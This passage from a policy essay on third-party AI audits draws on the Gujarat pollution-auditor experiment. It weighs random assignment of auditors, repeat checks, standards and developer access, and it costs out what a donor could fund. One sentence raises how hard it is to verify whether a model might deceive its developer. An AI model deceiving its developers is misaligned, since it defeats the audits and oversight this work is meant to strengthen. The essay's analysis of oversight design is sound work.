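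Adding large accounting firms to the list would make the draw less predictable, but the Italian results suggest a drawback if these firms know little about AI. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex fields such as finance. That seems sensible for AI too, though a long assignment gives auditors and the company's staff more time to become friends.

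### Checking a measurement twice

The experiment depended on measurements that a second team could repeat. Each pollutant had a legal limit, and the auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures. AI auditors have few settled limits to test against. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always works with the client to define what counts as a good result.

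Tests of AI systems are also hard to repeat, because the same question can produce different answers and the developer may have updated the model. A second team could still run an automated test several times on a saved copy of the same version, or check whether an auditor sampled the records it claimed to have read. A judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer would be much harder to check, because two careful, competent teams could disagree about it.

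The accuracy bonus therefore looks like the part of the package least suited to AI. If an auditor earned more for agreeing with a second team, it would have a reason to predict that team's opinion rather than report its own. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter offers a better alternative, in which each developer would admit several evaluators and let them publish how their conclusions differ.

### Access and consequences

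Pollution auditors could take their own samples from a chimney or drain, though plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder that day. An AI developer has far more control over what an auditor examines, and having a fund or clearinghouse pay the auditor would not change this. The fund or clearinghouse would need every contributing company to sign access terms before knowing which auditor it would get. Kahn reports that the European Code of Practice already calls on developers to give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks. Model access alone, however, would not let an auditor check how the company behaves.

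Gujarat's plants reduced their pollution mainly where they risked closure or losing their electricity, but the White House commitments are voluntary. An accurate report of poor safeguards might therefore embarrass a developer without forcing it to change anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

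### What a donor could fund now

A donor can't order a developer to accept an assigned auditor, but could pay for several parts of a better system before a government requires one.

Repeat checks look like the best use of a donor's money. They were part of the package of reforms that worked in the Gujarat experiment, and the state's regulator had still not introduced them years later. If outside organisations completed 30 limited reviews of AI systems a year and a donor paid a second team to repeat a random fifth of them, the six repeats would cost $2.7 million a year. This assumes $450,000 per repeat, the middle of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for the most basic audit. Repeat checks on released models could start immediately, but those on internal models would need the developer's permission.

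Standards are cheaper, and repeat checks would mean little without them. Evaluators wrote most of the existing standards, so a donor could pay experienced auditors, and scientists with no stake in the outcome, to help revise them. Fathom notes that the people who understand auditing and the people who understand how AI fails mostly belong to different professions. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also recommends public tools and accreditation, which donors could support in the same way.

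An assignment body would need few staff, and it could begin by offering free audits to developers who agreed to accept an approved auditor drawn at random. Duflo and colleagues started similarly, with money they had raised themselves, but the regulator supported them by sending plants a letter saying that the new rules applied. Without such backing, a developer could refuse a donor's offer or wait until it expected a good result. Thurnherr and colleagues propose a more modest role, a broker that would help evaluators and companies find each other.

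A donor could also test randomly assigning auditors to companies that use AI, since there are too few developers for an experiment. New York's employers would be good candidates because there are hundreds of them, and a second auditor with the same hiring data can recalculate an impact ratio exactly. The donor could offer free audits to a large group of employers, let half choose their auditor and assign the others one at random, then have another team repeat a sample of the audits from each half. Employers with poor results might decline to take part, so the trial would probably understate the amount of misreporting, but it would show whether random assignment makes a difference among those that join.
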